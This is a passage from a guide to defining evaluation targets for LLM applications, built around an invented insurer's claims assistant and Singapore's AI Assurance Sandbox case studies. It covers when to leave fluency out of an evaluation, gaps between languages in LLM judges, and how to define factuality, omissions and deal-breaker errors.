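Suppose the insurance assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month. The handlers guess that 5% are too informal and that 1% leave out an exclusion that decides the case. They expect to miss all the informal replies but catch four out of five missing exclusions, so 500 informal replies and 20 replies without the exclusion would reach policyholders each month. If an informal reply costs £2 in follow-up calls and a missing exclusion costs a policyholder £2,000, the monthly losses are £1,000 and £40,000. These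 are guesses, but the second loss would still be larger if the handlers had overestimated it tenfold. The calculation has to include policyholders' losses, because otherwise a valid claim that a policyholder never makes would count as a saving.

### What the Sandbox has reported since

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Each pair tests for up to three months and publishes a case study, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, because the latest group had 13 pairs. In May 2026 Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms.

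AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) gives participants a starter list of four risks: hallucination (the model making things up), undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a system misbehave). It also suggests considerations specific to the use, such as financial harm or a lack of human oversight. Participants don't have to test all four risks, but the organisers ask them to explain why they considered any part of the starter guidance irrelevant.

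The starter list seems to influence what participants choose. Fourtitude started from its own concerns in the pilot. It then returned with a different testing firm, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* lists exactly the four starter risks for Fourtitude's chatbot. Two case studies from 2026 cover the same four risks plus bias. One is about JobStreet, a recruitment site whose system tells candidates how well they fit a job. The other is about a voicebot that plays a patient so that medical students in Singapore can practise consultations.

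Both teams wrote down why each risk mattered, and their reasons show that they used "hallucination" differently. At JobStreet, a hallucination is a claim about a candidate that the candidate's profile does not support, and it could lead someone to apply for an unsuitable job. For the voicebot, one kind of hallucination is a patient who gave up smoking 15 years ago and later says it was 20. A team that lists "hallucination" as a risk therefore still has to define it. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a Sandbox test of a legal research assistant in which the testers treated the omission of important legal qualifications as a correctness problem. The team's other two priorities were leaks of the system's instructions and stability when users reword a question. It did not prioritize two of the starter risks, undesirable content and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

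Even a well-explained risk can be tested the wrong way. The medical school worried that the voicebot might understand some students' accents and speech patterns less well than others. But according to the AI Verify Foundation, the testers checked for bias by varying the speaker's tone from warm to aggressive. They also compared English with Chinese. Neither comparison shows whether a student with a strong accent gets a worse practice session.

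The Sandbox, like the pilot, keeps test results confidential by default. The voicebot team published some findings in words: the voicebot resisted manipulation better after fixes, tone made no difference to the simulated patient's behaviour, and updates had made the voicebot's handling of the two languages less stable. Without scores, readers can't tell from these findings whether the chosen risks were the right ones.

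### Four priorities and a limited test

One pilot case shows how a carefully chosen evaluation target can narrow before testing begins. An international wealth-management firm, which the AI Verify Foundation does not name, has an assistant for its relationship managers that searches internal documents, summarises what it finds and links to the sources. A manager always reviews the result.

The firm worked with LatticeFlow AI, a testing company. They gathered requirements from the EU's AI Act, financial regulators and technical standards, and named four priorities:

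1. Answers should be accurate, sound and relevant.
2. People should use the assistant for its intended purpose and within the rules.
3. Managers should be able to understand an answer and trace it to its source.
4. The firm should control the risks of relying on another company's model, such as hidden biases and security weaknesses.

The team then excluded the firm's own prompts and documents from the assessment for data-protection reasons. LatticeFlow supplied its own data instead, and the tests focused on the underlying model.

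This affected some priorities more than others. The fourth mostly concerns the model, so it got plenty of attention, including public tests for stereotyping, harmful text and resistance to manipulation. The foundation acknowledges that the bias tests do not directly reflect the intended use. For the first priority, LatticeFlow tested whether the system could faithfully retrieve known facts from a document database, and whether typing errors or irrelevant passages changed its answers. The database presumably held substitute documents, since the firm's own were off limits.

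None of the published tests checked whether the links led to the right documents or whether managers kept to the intended use. The firm did address both in the design, adding information about each document's validity and trying to narrow the permitted uses, for example with ready-made prompts. These measures are sensible, but the published account includes no measurement of whether they worked.

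Test results for a model don't transfer reliably to the applications that use it. Resaro tested a different financial assistant in the pilot. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on prompt structure and subject matter.

Testing the insurance assistant's model alone can overstate the share of drafts that are correct. Suppose the model describes the policy correctly in 97% of drafts when it receives the right clause, but the search finds the right clause for only 85% of questions. If every draft based on the wrong clause is wrong, about 82% of all drafts (0.97 × 0.85) are correct, compared with 97% when the model is tested alone.

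The tests thus left out the wealth-management firm's prompts and documents, although these probably have a large effect on whether a manager gets a correct answer and the firm had not judged them unimportant. Testers can leave out a quality that matters little until the use of the system changes. If they lack the access to test a quality that matters, the risk remains, and somebody should be trying to obtain access or find a substitute.

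Testers can often use substitutes for real data. Standard Chartered gave PwC its instructions and a set of mock clients. For JobStreet, AIDX invented candidates, and the site's owner, SEEK, paired them with real job advertisements and ran them through the actual system in a separate environment. According to the AI Verify Foundation, no real candidate's data left the company. The work took AIDX 40 working days and SEEK four. Invented candidates may lack the oddities of real ones, but this method tests the whole application. Five of the pilot's 17 pairs reported difficulties with confidentiality, privacy or security, so other teams will probably need a similar substitute.

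### Recording what is left out

Even a careful team can exclude a risk without explaining why. AIDX tested JobStreet's system for bias by race, gender and language, with reference to Singapore's guidelines on fair employment. It did not test for bias by age, marital status or disability, which the guidelines also cover, and the case study gives no reason. SEEK may have considered these risks small, or the testers may have run out of time, and a disabled candidate would want to know the reason.

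One line per exclusion is enough to prevent this. It should state what the team left out, the actual reason, who is responsible, what the team will do in the meantime, and when it will reconsider. To find the actual reason, the team can ask whether it would measure the quality if it had enough access and time. If it would, the reason is a lack of access or time rather than low priority.

The person responsible should have the power to change the situation. An engineer can't give labellers permission to read medical details, so making an engineer responsible for that wouldn't help.

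The invented insurer's record might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | Person responsible | Meanwhile | Reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to messages written to manipulate the assistant | Matters little for now, because a handler reads every draft | Head of claims | No action | Before any reply goes out unread |
| Correctness of replies to messages that mention illness or injury | No access: labellers may not read health details | Data protection officer | Handlers test 50 invented messages | When the officer approves a redacted sample |
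| Whether the search finds the right clause | No access: the supplier provides no record of the passages it retrieved | Head of engineering | Handlers flag drafts based on the wrong clause | When the supplier's contract comes up for renewal |
| Whether the company can show who approved each reply | Drafts can't reveal it | Head of internal audit | Auditors inspect the approval log | After each audit |
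| Whether repeated drafts of the same reply agree | Too expensive this quarter | Claims handler who owns the target | She runs 20 questions three times each | Next quarter |

The record also helps the head of claims to interpret the results. Suppose 8% of messages mention illness or injury and their drafts are untested, while 90% of the drafts for all other messages pass. The overall pass rate would be between 82.8% (0.92 × 90%), if every untested draft failed, and 90.8%, if every one passed. Labelling more ordinary messages wouldn't narrow that range, but testing the redacted sample could, if the data protection officer approves it.

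## Leaving out fluency and multilingual quality

Many teams would add fluency and multilingual quality to a record like the insurer's. Fluency is whether text is grammatical, natural and easy to read, regardless of its content. Multilingual quality is how well the system writes in each language it serves. It is often sensible to leave out fluency for an assistant that writes in English, but leaving out multilingual quality is riskier because a team can easily stop checking whether answers in other languages are correct.

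### Why teams measured fluency and why they stop

Fluency became a standard criterion because older systems often lacked it. Translation and summarisation programs dropped verbs, repeated phrases and put words in an order no native speaker would use. Readers could spot these faults quickly, and a system with fewer of them was usually better.

Today's chat models seldom write like that, at least in English. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 rated 76,993 replies from real chatbot conversations on a five-point scale. The replies averaged 4.05 for informativeness but 4.9 for clarity, a measure that includes fluency. Scores that high leave almost no room for improvement, so clarity would rarely separate a better system from a worse one. The rater was itself a language model and may have been generous. The study's human annotators rated other kinds of text,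 such as summaries and translations, so their scores can't confirm the figure for chat.

Teams also leave out fluency to save their experts' time. If a claims handler spends 20 seconds judging the fluency of each of 300 drafts, she loses 100 minutes she could have spent checking exclusions. That is a good reason not to have her judge fluency, but a colleague who knows nothing about insurance could do it instead.

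The InstructAI team left out fluency for a different reason. Its project manager told Szymanski and colleagues that fluency and similar checks "can be used for every LLM task", so they wouldn't capture what makes teaching advice good. This justifies keeping fluency out of a 90-minute workshop with teaching experts, but it doesn't show that the chatbot wrote fluently, so fluency would still need to be tested separately.

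### Three conditions for a safe exclusion

A team can safely leave fluency out of its evaluation if fluency failures are rare in a sample of real outputs and do little harm, and if the options it is comparing are equally fluent.

The first condition takes an afternoon to check. Suppose someone at the invented insurer reads 150 randomly chosen drafts and finds none that is ungrammatical or awkward. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of finding no failures in 150 drafts is (1 − p)^150, which falls to 5% when p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or 1.98%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 2% of drafts fail. Dividing 3 by the number of drafts gives nearly the same upper bound and is easier to remember. One failure among the 150 would raise the bound to about 3.1%.

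The result applies to the sample as a whole, which may contain very few drafts in some languages. The table shows what the insurer could conclude if its 150 faultless drafts were mostly in English.

| Language | Drafts read | Failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Spanish | 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Polish | 10 | 0 | 25.9% |

This sample gives the insurer grounds to drop fluency in English. It can't rule out that a quarter of the Polish drafts read badly.

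The second condition concerns how much work or harm the language faults cause. If 2% of the insurer's 10,000 monthly drafts are clumsy, and handlers take 30 seconds to repair each one, the repairs take only 100 minutes a month. But a handler who doesn't read Polish can't repair a Polish draft, and clumsy drafts would also do more harm if the insurer began sending replies unread. Some language faults are serious even when they are rare. If a sentence is so garbled that a policyholder can't tell whether the policy covers a leak, the team should fail the draft for what it conveys about cover, whether or not the team also measures fluency.

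The third condition follows from the first if the team samples every option. If two systems each fail at most 2% of the time, their failure rates can't differ by more than two percentage points. But a sample from the current system provides no evidence about a cheaper model the insurer might switch to next year.

Fluency can still separate systems clearly in smaller languages. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in several languages with identical settings. In English, an LLM judge gave the models average coherence scores of about 2.98 to 3.00 out of 3, too close to the maximum to help anyone choose between them. In Estonian, the models' average fluency scores ranged from 1.04 to 2.35.

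Three native speakers also read 100 of the Estonian conversations. They found most coherent but complained of a stiff, formal tone and phrases that seemed translated from English. Some of the phrasing reminded them of a "B2 level speaker, not a native" (B2 is upper-intermediate). A team choosing among these six models for Estonian customers would have lost useful information by leaving fluency out. Newer models may write better Estonian, but the team would have to check that on the models it was considering.

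### Whether a judge can ignore good writing

Leaving fluency out of an evaluation doesn't stop it from affecting the scores, because readers tend to believe text that is easy to read. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, attribute this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises ratings of separate qualities. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found nine that used impression-based rating scales to assess whether model outputs were factually correct and complete. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one. They also warn against treating fluency as trivial, because it strongly influences human judgement.

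A team using an LLM judge can write the exclusion into the prompt. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, publish separate prompts for relevance and fluency. In the relevance prompt, they instruct the judge to disregard fluency, grammar, elegance, confidence and formatting polish, and to declare a tie when both answers fully meet the request, so that it doesn't choose the better-written one. In the fluency prompt, they exclude relevance and factual accuracy, explaining that a "factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly". With each prompt, the judge writes a short assessment of each answer before giving any scores.

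The insurer could adapt this for its own judge: "Decide only whether each statement about cover agrees with the policy. Ignore grammar, style, length and confidence. If you cannot tell what a statement means, mark it unclear." The last sentence stops the judge from passing a garbled statement about cover just because it was told to ignore grammar.

A judge may not follow such an instruction. Bagaria and colleagues' medical judge, for example, kept most of its verdicts when they reversed the criterion. Older studies also found that polish sways LLM judges, though the models they tested are now several generations old. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises research in which LLM judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM and human judges.

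A newer experiment kept the content fixed and changed only the wording. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, paired emails by learners of Japanese with versions that native speakers had rewritten. Six language models read 145 pairs without any information about the writers and rated each writer from 1 to 5 on fluency, status (intelligence, competence and education) and solidarity, which included trustworthiness. All six rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4 rated the learners 0.95 points lower on fluency and 0.62 lower on status, compared with gaps of 1.11 and 0.57 for human raters.

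The models almost never mentioned competence when they explained their ratings, even though they had given the learners lower ratings for it. A team looking for this bias in a judge's explanations would probably miss it. The evidence is indirect, because the models were rating people rather than factual statements and were not told to ignore wording. Orita and colleagues show that wording can affect a score meant to measure something else, but they did not test how much an instruction to ignore it would help.

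In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The human examiners found citations of legal provisions that don't exist and warned that one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An LLM grader's assessments differed substantially from theirs. Fluent writing may have misled the grader, or it may have known too little about Polish procurement law. The exam results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

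The insurer can test whether fluency affects its judge's factuality scores by making the wording of 50 factually correct drafts clumsy and polishing 50 drafts that contain a wrong statement about cover, without changing what any draft claims. The judge's verdicts on the facts should stay the same. If it now fails ten of the clumsy but correct drafts, for example, fluency is still affecting the factuality score.

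### Separating style from correctness

How natural a Polish reply sounds doesn't determine whether it is correct. The insurer might reasonably decide not to measure naturalness, but it has no similar excuse for ignoring correctness, because a policyholder who gets a wrong answer in Polish loses as much money as one who gets it in English.

An overall failure rate can hide the difference between languages. Suppose 90% of the insurer's drafts are in English, and 5% of those contain a factual error. The other 10% are in Spanish or Polish, and 30% of those contain one. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. The head of claims might accept that rate without learning that it is 30% for Spanish and Polish. In a month with 10,000 drafts, 450 English drafts and 300 Spanish or Polish drafts would have errors, so a tenth of the drafts would account for 40% of the failures. If engineers then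 cut the English rate from 5% to 4%, the overall rate would fall to 6.6%, even though nothing had changed for people who write in Spanish or Polish.

The insurer has reason to expect such a gap, because the search has to match a Polish question to an English policy clause, which the model then has to express in Polish. Some mistakes involve both style and correctness. In Spain, an insurance excess is usually called a *franquicia*. If the assistant translates the English word literally as *exceso*, a policyholder may not realise that they have to pay that part of the bill. The team should count this as an error about cover even if it has chosen not to evaluate Spanish style.

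A simple random sample is a poor way to find the problem. Of 200 drafts, only about 20 would be in Spanish or Polish. If six of those were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. If the team read 100 Spanish and Polish drafts instead and the same share were wrong, the estimate would narrow to about 30%, plus or minus nine points. The team can then weight the results by traffic if it wants an overall figure. Resaro included 100 Mandarin samples in its test of the anti-money-laundering assistant, and the insurer would need at least that many for each language it wants to report separately.

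### How stable judges are across languages

If an LLM judge reads the answers, the team also has to check whether it works equally well in each language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. The models were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two models did little better than chance. Accuracy varied more between languages in subjects such as business and economics than in mathematics and engineering. An insurer may see similarly large gaps, because its questions depend on local rules and terms.

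In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) translated 419 comparisons from English into Chinese or a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the version. All four judges were most accurate in English. In Chinese, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. GPT-4.1 Mini also produced the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the changes, although removing 19 suspicious items made little difference. Judges are also inconsistent within one language. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in 13.6% of cases when Yin swapped the order of the two English answers.

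These two studies had judges choose between answers, whereas the insurer's judge has to pass or fail a single draft. The difference matters because a judge can score the same content higher in one language than in another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges and reward models, which are trained to score answers, the same professionally translated material in 23 languages. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom.

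Most of the scoring models still picked the better of two answers over 90% of the time, so a team that checked only this would think they were reliable. But when the researchers applied one pass mark to every language, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points with a reward model, and by up to about 20 points with the prompted judge GPT-4.1-mini. One reward model passed 23% of a set of English answers and 67% of their Ukrainian equivalents.

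For the insurer, a lenient judge would be most harmful in the language where the assistant is weakest. Suppose 30 of 100 Polish drafts are wrong, and the judge passes 12 of them but makes no other mistakes. The insurer would then see an error rate of 18% when the true rate is 30%.

Simply making the judge stricter in Polish isn't a reliable fix, because studies have found bias in both directions. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in less common languages, the opposite of the result in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. In their own study, most judges favoured an English answer over one in another language. Yin's judges usually called a tie between an answer and its translation, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often.

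Results can also vary with the quality being judged. Chung and Freienthal report that their judge ranked the six models similarly for fluency in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, but that its coherence rankings were almost unrelated across the three languages. The coherence result is hard to reconcile with their table of average scores, which puts the models in nearly the same order in each language. Their more useful finding is that translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed its scores by less than 0.05 points, so the insurer probably can't fix a judge that performs poorly in Polish by translating its instructions.

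There is often little evidence for any one language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that a small judge chose the better answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili, but it used only ten original answers in each language. The insurer should have a Polish-speaking handler label 100 Polish drafts and compare her labels with the judge's, then do the same for Spanish. If the judge does badly in one language, people should grade the drafts in that language.

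### Messages from people writing in a second language

Sorting results by language still misses policyholders who write to the insurer in English as a second language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested whether such users get worse answers. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of skill. They scored each English request from 1 to 4 on five aspects of writing, including vocabulary, organisation and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), then gave 5,000 of the requests to 34 openly available models.

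The answers rarely copied the spelling and grammar mistakes in the requests, but they got worse as the requests became less fluent. Each one-point drop in an aspect of a request's writing was associated with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. In the same analysis, using a model a tenth of the size lowered answer quality by about 0.21 points.

Part of this effect may have little to do with language. One of the strongest aspects was content, which covers how fully the writer develops an idea, and a less developed request gives a model less information. Among requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The LLM judge's scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human raters. The insurer therefore has a reason to look for a gap but can't predict its size from this study.

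The insurer can check for such a problem with little effort by including messages such as "pipe is break, water on all floor, you pay?" among its test questions. An engineer's neatly written questions would not reveal it. The team should judge the replies by the usual criteria for cover, since the policyholder needs the same facts however the question is written.

### When language quality is the product

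For a translation company, fluency is part of what the customer pays for. Norris and Yanishevsky (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, describe how their employer, Smartling, evaluates machine translations that clients publish without human editing. They call a translation publishable if it has no major or critical errors, even if it has minor ones. The errors that count include omissions, mistranslations and the wrong level of formality, which an English-speaking team might dismiss as style.

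None of the three conditions clearly holds here. Nobody can assume that failures are rare, a bad sentence goes straight to the public, and translation systems may well differ in how natural they sound. The severity rule can keep fluency in the target without failing every slightly awkward sentence. In their purpose-built evaluation, the researchers prompt the judge to check fluency and naturalness along with meaning and the client's terminology.

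They tested this prompt on nine sets of translations from English, covering logistics, IT and media, that professional linguists had already marked for errors. For comparison, they also tested a general checklist covering accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. In both cases, a statistical model combined the verdicts of three language models. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the system identifies publishable and unpublishable translations and equals 1 when it makes no mistakes.

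The general checklist scored between 0.56 and 0.58, and the purpose-built prompt between 0.46 and 0.55. This complicates the InstructAI team's reasoning, because criteria that fit every translation job did at least as well as criteria written for this one. But the comparison is probably biased towards the checklist, since the linguists had used the same kind of checklist to mark the errors.

Norris and Yanishevsky's scores look too low to support their conclusion that fully automated publishing decisions are viable. If 85% of translations were publishable, a system that approved every translation would score 0.46. The test sets were also small, at 60 to 149 segments each, and the results don't separate fluency errors from errors of meaning. The study is better evidence for how to define the target than for automating the decision.

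The insurer would be in a similar position if it began sending Polish replies that no Polish speaker had read. It could then use Smartling's rule and fail a reply for any language fault that a Polish-speaking handler considers major, but not for a sentence that is stiff but clear.

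## Defining factuality

A reply in Polish can be stiff but clear and still give the wrong excess. To define factuality, the insurer has to decide what a statement must agree with, how much text to judge at a time, whether an omission counts as an error, and how serious each mistake is.

### True, supported or not contradicted

A team can require each claim to be true, to be supported by the source documents the answer is supposed to be based on, or merely not to contradict those documents.

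In a hypothetical example, a policyholder tells the insurer that a pipe under the sink burst last night. The assistant's draft makes six claims. A handler checks them against the policy, then against anything else she can look up.

| Claim in the draft | True in the world | Supported by the policy | Not contradicted by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers water damage from burst pipes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
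| It excludes leaks that went on for more than 14 days | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The excess is £250 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repairs above £500 need approval first | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The claims line is open on Saturdays | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A water claim does not affect the renewal price | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The policy mentions neither opening hours nor renewal prices. The insurer's website confirms the Saturday hours, but under the insurer's pricing rules, a water claim does raise the renewal price.

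The statement about renewal passes under the loosest standard, even though it could persuade someone to claim £300 and lose more than that in higher premiums. The Saturday hours fail under the support standard, even though they are correct and useful. The truth standard gives the verdicts a policyholder would want, but it takes the most work to apply, because someone has to find evidence for statements on any subject.

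The scores also depend on which documents count as the source. If the team adds the website and the pricing rules, the source supports the Saturday hours and contradicts the claim about renewal, so all three standards give 83%. Adding documents may therefore settle more disagreements than debating the standards. An engineer would still want to know whether the assistant stated the Saturday hours without retrieving the website, because the next detail it states this way could be wrong.

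Teams can't tell from a ready-made measure's name which standard it applies. AI Verify Foundation warns that a "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source supports an output or only whether the source doesn't contradict it. It advises teams to ask an expert to review and approve the exact definition.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the standard in a judge's prompt affects the results. They collected 900 answers from three small models to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. A human annotator failed an answer if it contradicted the reference or made a specific untrue claim, and passed 499 of the 900. LLM judges then labelled the same answers using different prompts. One prompt was about faithfulness to the reference, and another was about factual correctness and treated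 missing information differently from contradiction.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 84. With the correctness prompt, they rejected 76 and 54, respectively. Because the two models' results differed so much with the same faithfulness prompt, a team can't assume that a capable judge will interpret a loosely worded standard as intended. However, GPT-5.4 missed 47 of the 401 wrong answers with the correctness prompt, compared with four with the faithfulness prompt.

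Most of the extra rejections probably came from true details that the short references didn't include. An insurance policy is much longer, so the difference should be smaller for the insurer. Valjakka and colleagues also accept that support is often the right standard for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

Whether a document supports a sentence is not always clear. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes sentences that a document supports explicitly from those that only follow from it. For example, no clause in the policy mentions a three-week leak, but the 14-day exclusion clearly applies to one. The insurer could accept an inference like this when the handler can name the clause and explain the step in one sentence.

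A mixed rule would suit the insurer best. Claims about cover, money and deadlines should be supported by the policyholder's documents or the insurer's written rules, because a handler may have to defend them in a dispute. Other claims only have to be true. If the handler can't verify a claim, she should fail it, since a policyholder couldn't rely on it either.

### One verdict for how much text

The team must also choose whether to judge individual claims, sentences or whole drafts. Suppose the six claims above fill three sentences, with the two about Saturdays and renewal in the last one. If the standard is truth, 83% of the claims and 67% of the sentences pass, but the draft as a whole fails.

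A system can score highly on individual claims and still produce many drafts that contain errors. If each claim has a 97% chance of being correct and errors occur independently, a draft with six claims has only an 83% chance of being free of errors (0.97⁶). If errors cluster in a few difficult drafts, a larger share of drafts will be free of errors.

The rate of invented content in clinical notes depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in model-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a different study, in which 11.5% of 356 notes contained invented content. The second system may not have been any worse, because a note has many sentences and any of them could contain an invention. At 1.47% per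 sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention if errors were independent.

Asking people for a single verdict on a whole text saves time, but they tend to forgive isolated errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five language models checked each sentence separately. All five flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection. A reviewer then read a sample and confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as errors.

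The statistical evidence is more mixed. On two collections, the average of the sentence verdicts matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models, but on the other two it did so for only three. Still, the confirmed errors are reason enough for the insurer's handler to mark individual claims first. A spreadsheet can then calculate whether the whole draft passes.

Scoring individual claims also has a weakness, because padding raises the score. If the assistant added six safe statements to the draft, such as "water can damage wooden floors", its truth score would rise from 83% to 92% (11 of 12) even though the false claim about renewal remained. The insurer should therefore check individual claims to find errors, and report the share of drafts with no wrong claims alongside the share of correct claims.

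### Precision, recall and omissions

Checking the claims in a draft can't reveal what the draft leaves out. Evaluators therefore use two measures:

precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = required facts that the answer includes ÷ all required facts

"Correct" here means correct by whichever standard the team has chosen. The required facts must come from outside the answer, for example from a list the handler writes before reading it. Suppose she lists five for the burst pipe: the four claims the policy supports, plus a request for photographs of the damage. The draft has 83% precision by the truth standard and 80% recall. A draft containing only "Your policy covers water damage from burst pipes" would have 100% precision and 20% recall.

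Some required facts matter more than others. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and combine the ratings into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts included, divided by the total weight of the required facts. The insurer's handler could give cover and the 14-day exclusion a weight of 1 each, the excess and the approval 0.75 each, and the photographs 0.25. A draft that left out only the photographs would score 93%, and one that left out only the exclusion 73%. Unweighted recall would be 80% for both.

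Jafari and colleagues measured the precision and recall of long answers from six models, none of them current. They conclude that the models did substantially better on precision. That was true for biographies and a set of mixed writing prompts, but in the third set, which covered 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

They counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved pages supported it, and their precision scores for biographies were 6% to 14%. Most of the claims that failed were unsupported rather than contradicted, so a score of 14% doesn't mean that 86% of the claims were false. Readers could easily think it does if a report gave the score without the standard.

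A list of required facts can become so long that every draft fails. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counted missing information as an omission only if it was in the reference text, clinically important and necessary for safe and effective care. The insurer could similarly require only facts whose absence could cause the policyholder to lose money or a valid claim.

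Omissions can do as much damage as invented claims. *Large language models in healthcare* gives the example of a missing contraindication, a reason why a patient shouldn't have a treatment. Telling someone with a three-week leak that the policy covers burst pipes, without mentioning the 14-day exclusion, leaves them with a false belief even if every statement in the draft is true. To avoid penalizing a draft twice for the same omission, the insurer can count it under factuality if it makes the remaining claims misleading, and under relevance otherwise.

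### Facts that decide the case

Precision gives every claim the same weight, so the most important fact in a long answer can be wrong with little effect on the score. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* with 6,733 questions. They had a language model answer each question, then produce one version with the key fact removed and another with it falsified. In one example, the answer gives the number of planets in the solar system as nine instead of eight but is otherwise correct.

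For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision only from 82.6% to 76.6%, and removing the fact made no real difference (82.8%). The original answers contained about 22 claims on average, so one extra error lowers precision by about 4.5 points.

Wanner and colleagues then had a model mark the claims vital to the question, and flagged any answer with an unsupported vital claim. This caught 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the originals may have contained real errors, but 45% is still too high for a team to rely on the flag without checking it.

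The insurer could give errors different weights, but Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. A short list of deal-breakers is easier to defend. For a question about damage, the handler might decide that a draft fails if it is wrong about whether the policy covers the damage, about an exclusion that decides the case, or about the excess. She should write the list before anyone labels drafts, so that the severity of an error doesn't depend on who reads the draft. The pass rule covers how these failures combine with failures on other criteria.

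### Polyp counts at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, faced such a deal-breaker in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Its system reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on any tissue removed, then writes a summary that recommends when the patient should return. The hospital hoped eventually to use the system without a person checking every summary.

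The recommendations follow an American guideline that depends heavily on the number and size of adenomas, polyps that can develop into cancer. *Navigating the Terrain of Post-Polypectomy Surveillance* lists the intervals in the 2020 version, including these:

| Finding | Next colonoscopy |
|---|---|
| 1–2 adenomas, all under 10 mm | 7–10 years |
| 3–4 adenomas, all under 10 mm | 3–5 years |
| 5–10 adenomas, all under 10 mm | 3 years |
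| Any adenoma of 10 mm or more | 3 years |
| More than 10 adenomas | 1 year |

If a summary lists two small adenomas when the patient had five, the patient could return for follow-up four to seven years late. The hospital's system extracts eight key facts, so a score that weighted them equally would still give this summary 88% (7 of 8). As the AI Verify Foundation points out, a wrong polyp count can invalidate a summary that otherwise scores well. The hospital had been using a ready-made summary score but doubted it was reliable enough.

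SoftServe, the testing firm, worked with about 100 anonymised past reports for which experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendations. Hospital staff changed the system's instructions so that it also output the eight facts in a fixed format, which simple scripts could compare with the experts' versions. A separate test compared the recommendations. SoftServe also wrote the guideline's decision tree as a program that takes the facts and works out which recommendation should follow.

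Checking the steps separately helps locate a fault. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the system has misapplied the guideline. If a fact is wrong but the system's recommendation matches the program's for the extracted facts, the fault is in the extraction.

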